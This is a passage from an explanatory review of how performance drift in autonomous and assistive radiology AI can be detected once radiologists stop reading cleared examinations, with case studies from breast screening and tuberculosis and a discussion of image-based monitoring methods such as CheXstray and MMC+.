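# Detecting performance drift in imaging AI once radiologists stop reading the studies

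## What human reading reveals about an algorithm, and what is lost without it

Radiology departments use algorithms to look for disease on X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Usually the algorithm marks a suspicious region or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, still reads the images and writes the report. A few products report an examination as normal without any radiologist reading it. This is called autonomous reporting, and examinations reported as normal this way are called cleared examinations.

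Performance drift is a change over time, from any cause, in how accurately a deployed algorithm sorts examinations. For example, software that used to miss three cancers in a hundred might begin to miss nine after a hospital replaces a scanner, a screening programme starts inviting younger women, or the manufacturer sends out an update. As long as radiologists read every study, they come across the extra misses during ordinary work. Once they stop, someone needs another way to detect the misses, and there is no agreement yet on which method to trust.

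### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

For each examination, the algorithm computes a score, which is higher the more closely the examination resembles the diseased examples in its training data. Somebody has to choose an operating point, the threshold score above which the algorithm passes an examination to a radiologist. Under autonomous reporting, every examination below the threshold gets a normal report, and the share of all examinations that the algorithm clears in this way is its normal-call rate.

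Oxipit's explainer *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes a very cautious operating point for chest X-rays, at which any image that raises the slightest suspicion of an abnormality goes to the hospital's radiologist. The company estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may be normal, yet it offers to automate only up to 30% of the daily workload. Because of this caution, many normal X-rays still go to a doctor.

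Sensitivity is the share of examinations with disease that the algorithm passes to a radiologist (or flags, if it only raises alerts). Specificity is the share of examinations without disease that it clears. Lowering the algorithm's threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer et al., 2023), a proposal for managing the safety of radiology software over its whole life, recommends that hospitals test different thresholds on local data before an algorithm goes live, because the best balance depends on the local population.

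Neither number is meaningful without ground truth, the best available answer to whether disease was present. A biopsy can supply it for a suspicious lump, but bleeding inside the skull usually provides no tissue to test, so people have to read the same images again. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) assessed a detector of brain haemorrhage against a consensus between the original radiology report and a further reading by a radiologist with seven years' experience. This is a respectable standard, but it still depends on radiologists' interpretation of images.

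### Where drift comes from

An acquisition shift is a change in the images that comes from equipment, image processing or technique, with the patients unchanged. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) names it as the usual explanation for drift and lists new protocols, new image processing, and added or replaced devices as causes. The same breast then produces slightly different pixels, which changes the algorithm's score while the threshold stays the same.

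A population shift is a change in who comes for examination or in how common the disease is among them. If cancer becomes more common but looks the same, sensitivity does not change and the number of misses grows in proportion. At 97% sensitivity, 700 cancers yield 21 misses and 1,000 yield 30. If the mix of patients shifts toward denser breasts or smaller tumours, sensitivity can fall.

The remaining source is a new version of the algorithm, which can change the score of every image from one day to the next. In principle this is the easiest to check, because both versions can run on the same scans, as Tombach and colleagues did with 2,960 head CTs. But someone has to tell the hospital that the version has changed, and the scans need ground truth.

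### What is already on the market

At least two products hold European certificates for autonomous reporting. Oxipit's ChestLink, which clears normal chest X-rays, came out in 2022, according to the web page *Oxipit* by Sectra, the Swedish imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026. ChestLink carries the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU law, in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes for medical devices. The Berlin company Vara obtained the same class of certificate for screening mammograms in September 2026. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that Vara pairs the product with monitoring software that can return a site to full radiologist reading.

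In both cases, much of the evidence was collected while people were still reading the studies. *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, Oxipit's announcement of the certificate, describes how ChestLink is installed. An audit of past images comes first, followed by a supervised phase in which Oxipit's staff and the hospital's radiologists validate each report, and then autonomous operation. Oxipit's chief executive reported zero clinically relevant errors in the pilot stage, which covered more than 500,000 X-rays. The company made this count itself, and could only have done so during a supervised phase. Vara cites PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, but as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested radiologists reading with AI support.

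### Checking the algorithm against the report

After installation, hospitals mostly check an algorithm by comparing its output with the radiologist's report. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that the most common method was to make this comparison by hand, after the fact. Radiologists have to write reports anyway, so labelling the studies takes no extra work. For example, whether the report records a haemorrhage can be compared with whether the algorithm raised an alert. Somebody then looks into the disagreements.

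Doing this by hand for thousands of scans takes more time than most departments have, so several groups use large language models to read the reports. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, describes a prototype for brain CT scans. They built it because most buyers of commercial algorithms cannot measure drift themselves and have to rely on the vendor. The system matches the algorithm's results with the final reports, has a panel of language models vote on whether each report describes a bleed, and calculates the algorithm's accuracy.

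In the full evaluation, Flanders and colleagues ran 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals through a commercial haemorrhage detector, which flagged 1,469. They used nine language models to read the closing summary of every report. Two of the team's radiologists checked 1,726 summaries by hand, mostly ones where the models and the detector disagreed, and set aside 236 (14%) because the wording was too vague or incomplete to show whether there was a bleed. A summary such as "no change" can be clear to a colleague who has seen the previous scan, but it doesn't show on its own whether there is a bleed.

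The team also scored the detector four times on the same scans, changing only which language models supplied the reference answer. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.522 with GPT-4o alone and 0.571 with all nine models. A hospital that swapped its language model halfway through the year could therefore record a change in accuracy that had not happened. Flanders and colleagues also acknowledge that the radiologists had seen the detector's result before they wrote their reports. Where it swayed them, the comparison overstates the detector's accuracy.

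*Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, by Carey, summarises a study with cleaner results from Baylor College of Medicine and the Radiology Partners Research Institute. A detector made by the company Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices. Radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged scans, chosen at random, and ChatGPT-4 Turbo labelled the matching reports. It produced 120 true positives, 79 true negatives and one false negative, on a report that described an evolving fluid collection. All 120 of its positive labels were therefore right (its positive predictive value), as were 79 of its 80 negative labels (its negative predictive value).

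Those values measure how well ChatGPT read the reports. The detector did less well, since about 36% of its flags were overcalls. In 3.5% of the sample, though, the radiologist's report missed a bleed that the detector had correctly flagged.

When every scan has a radiologist's report, this kind of monitoring can be very precise. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), a conference abstract on using language models to monitor algorithms after installation, puts the sensitivity of a haemorrhage detector in use at 92.2%, with a confidence interval of 91.2% to 93.2%. At clearance by the US regulator, the figure was 93.6%, with a much wider interval of 86.6% to 97.6%. Sensitivity in use was lower among outpatients, at 87.4%, though with a wide interval. The American College of Radiology now runs a national registry, Assess-AI, on the same principle. According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice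 Parameter for Imaging AI*, the registry uses language models to extract labels from reports and measures how often the algorithm agrees with them.

### When the algorithm writes the report

When an algorithm clears an examination, it also produces the report, so comparing its output with the report gives perfect agreement regardless of the algorithm's accuracy. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on the prospects for such products in the United Kingdom, states that the usual discrepancy audits are no longer available once radiologists leave the reporting process. According to the paper, adverse event reports are also unlikely to fill the gap, because so few people file them for medical devices.

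When radiologists stop reading the mammograms that an algorithm calls normal, they lose the ability to catch its missed cancers, but they still catch its false alarms. After a false alarm, a radiologist opens the images, sees a normal breast and records the mistake within days. When the algorithm misses a cancer, the woman gets a letter telling her that all is well, and no radiologist has looked at the images. She may find a lump a year later, or her next mammogram may show the cancer, but nobody can trace it back to the algorithm's error without reviewing the old images.

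Statisticians call the general problem partial verification. Only some patients get the test that establishes ground truth, and the result under evaluation determines which ones. Sensitivity then looks too high because missed cases are not counted. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, radiologists and an algorithm between them found 267 bleeds in 4,946 head CTs from 2020. The algorithm flagged 234 and missed 33, a sensitivity of 88%. Only the radiologists' reports revealed those 33 misses. If nobody had read the unflagged scans, the record would have shown 234 bleeds, all flagged, and a sensitivity of 100%. The true total may be higher than 267, since any bleed that both missed would not be recorded. In the ChatGPT study, the detector had flagged all 200 scans reviewed, so the study could likewise count overcalls but not misses.

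The size of the distortion depends on how many misses come to light by some other route. Let F be the diseased examinations that the algorithm flags, M the ones it clears, and v the share of M that anyone ever verifies. Then:

- true sensitivity = F / (F + M)
- measured sensitivity = F / (F + vM)

If v, the fraction of the algorithm's misses that are verified, is 1, measured sensitivity equals true sensitivity. If v is 0, measured sensitivity is 100% however bad the algorithm is. For values in between, dividing the number of verified misses by v would correct the figure, but v is unknown in routine care.

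### The example programme

A hypothetical breast screening programme allows a numerical comparison of the ways to catch a fault. Of the 100,000 women it screens each year, 700 have a visible cancer, meaning one that a good reader could find on the mammogram. The algorithm clears 60% of examinations and passes the rest to radiologists. It clears 21 of the 700 visible cancers before the fault and 63 after it.

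| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Visible cancers passed to a radiologist | 679 | 637 |
| Visible cancers cleared | 21 | 63 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 91% |
| Specificity | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Cleared examinations for each cleared cancer | 2,857 | 952 |
| Measured sensitivity, no cleared cancer verified | 100% | 100% |
| Measured sensitivity, one cleared cancer in ten verified | 99.7% | 99.0% |

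The starting values are realistic. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. Sending only the high-scoring ones to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The threefold rise in misses is an assumption, chosen to be serious but not implausible.

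Each year, 42 more women with a cancer that a radiologist could have seen receive a normal report, yet most of the figures in the table barely change. Specificity is the same to one decimal place. The table holds the number of cleared examinations at 60,000 for simplicity, but adding the 42 would only raise the normal-call rate from 60.00% to 60.04%. If one missed cancer in ten is discovered, measured sensitivity falls by 0.7 points when true sensitivity falls by six.

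Three answers to this problem have serious support. The first is label-free monitoring, in which software tracks the incoming images, the scores and the normal-call rate for signs of change, without knowing which women have cancer. It can run every day on every examination, but its supporters have to show that the changes it detects are the ones that cause misses. The second is to track patient outcomes, above all interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. These are real diagnoses, but they can take years to accumulate. The third is a sampling audit, in which radiologists read a chosen part of the cleared examinations. An audit restores the missing labels directly, but it uses the working time that autonomous reporting was supposed to save. In the example programme, a radiologist reading cleared mammograms at random would read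 about 950 for each missed cancer, even after the fault.

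## Recorded cases of imaging AI changing after installation

Whether anyone notices drift depends largely on whether it pushes an algorithm's scores up or down. When scores rise, more examinations cross the threshold and radiologists get extra work the same day, whereas when scores fall, the algorithm clears examinations it used to pass on and radiologists have less to read. In the example programme, an upward fault that raised the share passed to radiologists from 40% to 60% would add 20,000 mammograms a year to their lists, while the downward fault in the table removes 42.

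### Machines that raised recalls

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, documented an upward fault in 2023. They ran Mia, a breast cancer detector made by Kheiron, on 55,916 past examinations of women aged roughly 50 to 70. As is usual in British screening, two people had read every mammogram and a third had settled any disagreement. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

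Mia had a recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) of 48.3% on the 45,444 examinations kept back for testing, using a threshold Kheiron had fixed in advance. The service had recalled 5.0% of the whole group. The team's radiologist Gerald Lip said in the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Mia was "too sensitive" at this stage.

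Kheiron then used a separate set of local images to choose a higher threshold, but a second problem became apparent. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each. Image files record the machine's software version, and the jumps matched an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed in much the same range, 3.8% to 6.9% before and 2.5% to 7.9% after.

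The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the machine software. With both thresholds in place, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found (91.4%), compared with 261 for the first reader. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. The adjustment spared about 16,000 women a recall, but Mia flagged 21 fewer of the screen-detected cancers than the 298 it had caught at the original threshold.

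A weekly count of flagged examinations for each machine would have revealed this fault without anyone reading a normal mammogram. The counts jumped on four machines at four different times, which points to the equipment rather than a change in the women screened. Human reading mattered more for the repair, because Kheiron needed confirmed cancers to set the new thresholds. Too few dated from after the upgrade, so the team had to supply 35 more.

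The repair can also cause the opposite error. Images from version 1.7 get lower scores, so applying the version 1.8 threshold to a machine still running 1.7 would make Mia miss cancers it should flag. The mammography dataset in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* already includes 2,248 examinations from the later version 1.9. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, documents a wide range of image-processing versions and settings, and changes in them over time. The auditors did not run an algorithm on the images, so it is unclear how many of these differences matter. Ultrasound has the same problem. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, some breast cancer models still performed adequately after an update to the scanner's software, and others did poorly.

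Google had a similar problem in London, this time on live examinations. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's algorithm on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to count interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. By that standard, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. Its sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the screening visit itself.

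Kelly and colleagues then ran the algorithm in silent mode, on live examinations but with no effect on care, at 12 sites in two London services. This phase lasted about eight weeks from late 2023 and covered 9,266 examinations. The team had set the operating points on images from around 2016. After roughly two weeks, the algorithm was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Outcomes were not yet known, so the team used the recall rate as a substitute and raised the thresholds. The algorithm's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services.

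The algorithm still ranked mammograms as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen normal examination, was 0.98 in both phases. Kelly and colleagues point to a newer mammography machine, the Selenia Dimensions, which was also the model in Scotland. Among the past mammograms, the algorithm had recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on the older Hologic model. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap between them and the algorithm, and the mix of cases had changed. The team did not work out how much each cause contributed.

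A simple count of recalls would have caught this change as well, since the algorithm had recalled only 6.5% of the past mammograms. Human readers were assessing the same women in the same weeks, so the team could also rule out a rise in suspicious-looking breasts as the cause of the extra recalls.

The London data would have been much less useful for detecting a fault that made the algorithm miss more cancers. Eight weeks produced 73 cancers. An algorithm would miss about two of them at the example programme's 97% sensitivity and between six and seven at 91%, a difference that chance could easily obscure. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers.

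### A machine that lowered them

The downward case comes from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial algorithm ProFound AI on 22,673 screening mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites, on machines from three manufacturers. The algorithm gives each examination a score up to 100. The team looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together and then for each machine.

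| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Cancers found by radiologists at screening | 62 | 20 | 33 |
| Share flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers not flagged at the shared threshold | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Share flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
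| Cancers not flagged at its own threshold | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A lower cancer rate does not explain the low Philips scores, because radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on the Philips machine, more than on either of the others. According to an executive at iCAD, which makes the algorithm, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect that too few came from Philips. The algorithm's licence nonetheless covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed.

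Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would have hidden most of the problem. At the shared threshold, it was 80.5% on the Philips machine and 83.7% on the Siemens. The Philips machine produced few false alarms, which offset most of the effect of its missed cancers on the average.

Blum and colleagues conclude that each type of machine needs its own threshold, and that a programme may have to stop using an algorithm on some machines. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 recovered only four of the 12 cancers. Separate thresholds would also require radiologists who read images from several machines to remember that a score of 20 means something different on each. These results are based on few cancers, so the confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips machine at the shared threshold was wide, from 48% to 81%.

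This is a difference between machines rather than a change over time, but one of the six sites did replace its machine during the study. A site that swapped a Siemens for a Philips without changing the threshold would move from one column of the table to the other in a day. The team knew about the 12 cancers only because two radiologists had read every mammogram. If the algorithm had been clearing examinations on its own, those 12 women would have received normal results. Someone comparing the machines would have seen 5.0% against 23.5%, but could not have told from those figures whether any cleared examinations contained cancers. The programme's overall share of 18.6% would not have revealed a problem.

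### New versions of the algorithm

Tuberculosis screening comes close to autonomous reporting. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. Manufacturers often release new versions of the software, sometimes every year.

In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions of the software on the chest X-rays of 9,912 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. With the threshold at 40, version 5 would have sent 27.0% of people for testing and missed 20 of the 99 cases. Version 6 would have sent 45.9% and missed 11, and version 7 would have sent 10.3% and missed 33.

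A clinic that updated from version 6 to version 7 without changing the threshold would therefore have tripled its missed cases, the same factor as the invented fault in the example programme. Yet version 7 was no worse at ranking X-rays, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.79. The scale of the scores had changed, with the median falling from 35 to 11 and the threshold that best matched a radiologist's sensitivity falling from 47 to 20. The clinic's laboratory bill would have fallen by more than three-quarters, which a manager could easily mistake for the benefit of a better product. The figure of 33 may be too low, because the study took sputum only from people with symptoms or a version 5 score above 25 and so did not record cases outside those groups.

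In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) compared software versions on 12,890 of the X-rays taken at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where staff asked everyone for sputum whatever the X-ray showed. Version 7 of CAD4TB was clearly better than version 6, with an AUC of 0.903 against 0.823. But at an unchanged threshold of 60, version 7 missed more patients, as sensitivity fell from 92% to 88% while the share of tests saved rose from 43% to 55%. A rival product, qXR, lost almost no sensitivity after an update, going from 93.0% to 92.5% at a threshold of 50. Users could not have predicted which of the two products would need a new threshold.

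The Dhaka centres would have caught the change without a radiologist, because everyone had a sputum test to serve as ground truth. Breast screening has no equivalent, because women with normal mammograms don't have biopsies.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a mammography product, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations with known outcomes. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. If a programme had cleared every examination scored 1 to 7, version 1.7 would have missed 32 of the 737 cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 would have missed 10. But 11 of the 737 cancers had the top score under version 1.7 and lost it under version 2.1, and both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious of three of those 11. Among 200 interval cancers,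 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total with that score fell by one.

Few such comparisons exist. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) was the first independent test of successive versions of that software, another tuberculosis product that the World Health Organization recommends. Fehr and colleagues complain that manufacturers treat the differences between versions as trade secrets, so users have to guess whether an update calls for a new threshold.

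### Changes in who comes for examination

COVID-19 abruptly changed hospitals' patient populations. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tracked a chest X-ray classifier's performance on 239,235 images from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the virus arrived. The classifier's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed during the first wave, but statistical checks on the images and outputs detected a change.

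That average offers limited reassurance because it measures only how well the classifier recognises findings it already has labels for. Kore and colleagues warn that software which sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal could call a new disease normal. The average can also hide losses on single findings. When the team simulated shifts in the mix of patients between hospital sites, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, while the figures for individual diseases changed more. For an algorithm that clears examinations, the relevant number would be how many COVID-19 X-rays it called normal, which cannot be worked out from an average over 14 other findings.

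*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports on a COVID-19 detector running live in 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The share of scored X-rays that came from infected patients fell from 20.4% in the first week, in November 2020, to 4.8% between January and mid-March 2021, but the AUC was 0.70 in both periods. A fall in prevalence alone should not affect AUC, so a steady AUC is what one would expect if the disease looked the same on the images. Before installation, the detector had a higher AUC of 0.80 on X-rays from July 2020, but that set covered all adults, while the live one left out patients already known to be infected. The team checked the detector's results against laboratory swab tests, so they could have spotted a decline even if no radiologist had opened an image.

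A change in the age of the people screened may matter more than either of these. In Dhaka, every version of both products did worse on older people and on those who had previously had tuberculosis. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports the same pattern for South Africa and Lesotho, where the best threshold also differed between groups of patients. A programme that began inviting older people would lose accuracy even if its equipment and software stayed the same. Radiologists would also do worse, since in Dhaka their specificity was 75.6% for the youngest group and 47.9% for the oldest.

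### Why the record leans towards false alarms

In Scotland and London, researchers saw an algorithm's recall rate jump above its expected level. Researchers found the losses of detection on the Philips machine and with version 7 of CAD4TB only because they went back to archived images whose diagnoses they already knew. None of these cases comes from a service in which an algorithm was issuing normal reports on its own.

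These causes can move scores up or down. A new machine raised scores in London, while in St. Gallen the Philips images scored about ten points lower than the others after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. CAD4TB's thresholds moved up with one version and down with the next. A single change in image processing can upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, as a simulated sharpening update did in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, where realigning the scores restored it. If updates lower scores about as often as they raise them, more cases of falling scores should exist than have been published.

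One reason for the gap is what people choose to monitor. When Kelly and colleagues readjusted the algorithm in London, they set two limits: its recall rate should not exceed the first reader's by more than two percentage points, and the expected number of disagreements needing a further opinion should stay below 2.5 times the usual level. Both limits are ceilings, so the algorithm would have met them even if the new machines had lowered the scores and it had stopped recalling almost anyone. The limits were reasonable in a study where people read every mammogram, but a service that copied them after its radiologists had stopped reading would have no protection against an algorithm that recalls too few people, which is the more dangerous fault.

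Another reason is that recall rates are easier to check than detection. A recall rate is available the same week and requires no diagnosis, but a fall in detection shows up only against an archive of confirmed disease. In breast screening, that archive has come from people reading every image.

Few reports of harm are filed for medical devices, and those that are filed are hard to tie to a cause. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the links between software updates and reported problems are incomplete. If a woman reports a missed cancer, there may be no way to tell which version of the algorithm, or of the mammography machine's software, was running on the day of her examination.

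## The case for automatic monitoring: changes in the incoming images

Several of the recorded faults began when the images changed, as happened with the new mammography machines in London and the software upgrade in Scotland. Supporters of monitoring the incoming images hope to catch such a change on the day it happens, before the algorithm has missed many cancers.

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), which describes a monitoring system from Microsoft and Stanford, argues for automatic monitoring partly by pointing to the work the alternatives require. Asking radiologists to rate each result adds to their workload. Periodic audits need experts to choose and label cases repeatedly, and someone has to decide when to audit and on which data. The paper adds that neither approach suits an algorithm that has no contact with a radiologist, such as one used for autonomous screening.

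Monitoring adds very little computing time. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) timed several monitoring methods on batches of 200 chest X-rays. The slowest took about six milliseconds per batch once the algorithm had processed the images.

### From images to an alarm

The hospital first chooses a reference period for which the algorithm's accuracy has been measured, such as the three months before it went live.

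Software then reduces each image to a set of numbers. Some come from the file header, where the machine records the patient's age and sex, the manufacturer, the view and the exposure settings. A neural network computes others, called features, to describe what the image looks like. There may be 128 or 1,024 features per image, and few match anything a radiologist could name. Most systems also include the scores from the algorithm being monitored.

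Next, the software compares recent images, usually from the past 30 days, with the reference images. For a single number, such as exposure, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value x, it takes the share of reference images at or below x, F_ref(x), and the same share of recent images, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

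If 40% of the reference mammograms had an exposure below some level and 55% of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.15. With n reference images and m recent ones, a gap above roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) should occur by chance only one time in 20. In the example programme, that threshold is about 1.7 percentage points when a month's 8,333 mammograms are compared with a three-month reference set of 25,000.

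Testing hundreds of features one at a time is clumsy, so many researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all of them at once. It measures whether two images from the same period are more alike, on average, than two from different periods. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the software shuffles the images between the periods several hundred times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

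Dozens of separate results would overwhelm a hospital, so the last step combines them into one alarm. CheXstray rescales each result by how much it normally fluctuates, then adds them up, giving more weight to results that correlated with accuracy on earlier, labelled data.

### CheXstray and its successor

Soin and colleagues tested the system on PadChest, a public collection that preserves the order in which a Spanish hospital took its X-rays. They used the 2013 images as the reference and the 2014 images to simulate a year of practice. Accuracy did not drop noticeably on the 2014 images, so the team had to create the drift.

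The team first replaced the images from June onwards with hard cases, which were diseased lungs the classifier had scored low or healthy ones it had scored high. The harder the cases, the further both the AUC and the combined score fell. The two fell together partly because the team had set the combined score's weights using hard cases chosen in the same way. Without the weights, the combined score barely separated mild deterioration from severe.

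Another simulation added side views to the stream, although the classifier had been trained only on frontal ones. The classifier's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. The combined score, which centres on zero in normal conditions, fell to about −4 and then −8. When the team added X-rays of children, the score fell much more sharply than the classifier's accuracy on pneumonia did. Soin and colleagues still consider this alarm useful because regulators rarely clear such products for children.

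These are large, obvious changes, as are those in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, which reports simulations in which a monitor detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. A hospital would want to know if it started sending children's X-rays to an algorithm meant for adults, but it would probably find out without statistics.

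*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor, MMC+, on real drift, using 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. MMC+ measures how far apart two sets of images are instead of testing whether they differ at all, because with thousands of images even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. It also reports a margin of uncertainty. It takes its features from a general medical-image model, so hospitals no longer have to train their own.

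The threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. The chance that a value falls k or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Merkow and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm in each 30-day window, which gives k = √99, or about 10. The hospital can therefore set the threshold before any drift has occurred.

MMC+ stayed below 10 until the pandemic and rose above that level about four weeks after Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. Much of the delay comes from the 30-day window, which at first contained mostly older images. In the example programme, a fault that went unnoticed for four weeks would lead to about three extra missed cancers, so even a successful alarm with this delay would not prevent all the harm.

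The score was only loosely related to accuracy. Merkow and colleagues counted how often the AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average. For an enlarged heart, the AUC stayed in that range in 71% of windows with scores below the threshold and 5% of those above it, and the classifier had got worse. For lung opacity the figures were 83% and 10%, but the classifier had improved. For a collapsed lung, the AUC stayed within its (very wide) normal range throughout. Merkow and colleagues call a high score "a sensitive but not specific indicator" of changes in performance. These results come from one hospital and one event, and four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products.

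The header fields helped explain the drop in performance on enlarged hearts. Before the pandemic, fewer than 20% of the X-rays were taken from front to back, a view that makes the heart look bigger. By mid-2020 the share had passed 40%.

The score then stayed high for the rest of the study, more than a year. Choosing the last three months of 2020 as a new reference period brought it back to normal, although the classifier was still worse at recognising enlarged hearts. A hospital that resets its monitor before checking the algorithm's accuracy would be treating the fault as normal.

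### How many images a comparison needs

Kore and colleagues compared three ways to monitor their classifier, whose average AUC stayed steady through the first wave of COVID-19. The monitors used features of the images, the classifier's outputs for 14 findings, or both. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. It was usually the most sensitive to simulated changes in the mix of patients, but the monitor that used only the outputs was nearly as sensitive. An algorithm that gives each mammogram a single score would probably provide less information than 14 outputs do.

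The combined monitor's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with X-rays of men only. With 500 images, the monitor never came close to raising an alarm, even when half the sample was replaced. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm when 40% was replaced.

The example programme takes about 15 days to collect 4,000 mammograms. But if ten machines share the work equally and only one develops a fault, collecting 4,000 images from that machine takes nearly five months.

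Increases in some patient groups were also much easier to detect than in others. The combined monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. This may be partly because older patients already made up 62% of the hospital's X-rays, though Kore and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. In the tuberculosis studies from Dhaka, the software performed worst on older people.

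### Telling one cause from another

A hospital needs to know what kind of change has occurred, because the remedies differ. If disease has become more common, adjusting the algorithm's outputs may be enough, but the same adjustment can worsen performance if the cause is a new scanner.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a way to distinguish a change in disease prevalence from a change in the images themselves without diagnoses. Their software first checks for any change in the algorithm's outputs and in image features. If it finds one, it estimates the current prevalence from the outputs, then resamples the reference images to match. If the features no longer differ, a change in prevalence explains the original difference. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further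 comparison of outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too.

The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, the software correctly identified a change in prevalence 91% of the time and a change in the images 87% of the time. When both had changed, it was right 75% of the time.

The method would probably work less well for cancer screening than it did in these tests. In the chest X-ray test, the team raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 4% to 20% or more. The mammography test used four categories of breast density, all of them common. In the example programme, 250 examinations would contain fewer than two visible cancers, too few to estimate a change in the cancer rate.

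The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, since both alter the images. Its "prevalence" category covers only part of population shift. It would classify both an increase in women with dense breasts and a new detector as changed images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest using header data to tell the two apart.

### Harmless alarms and silent faults

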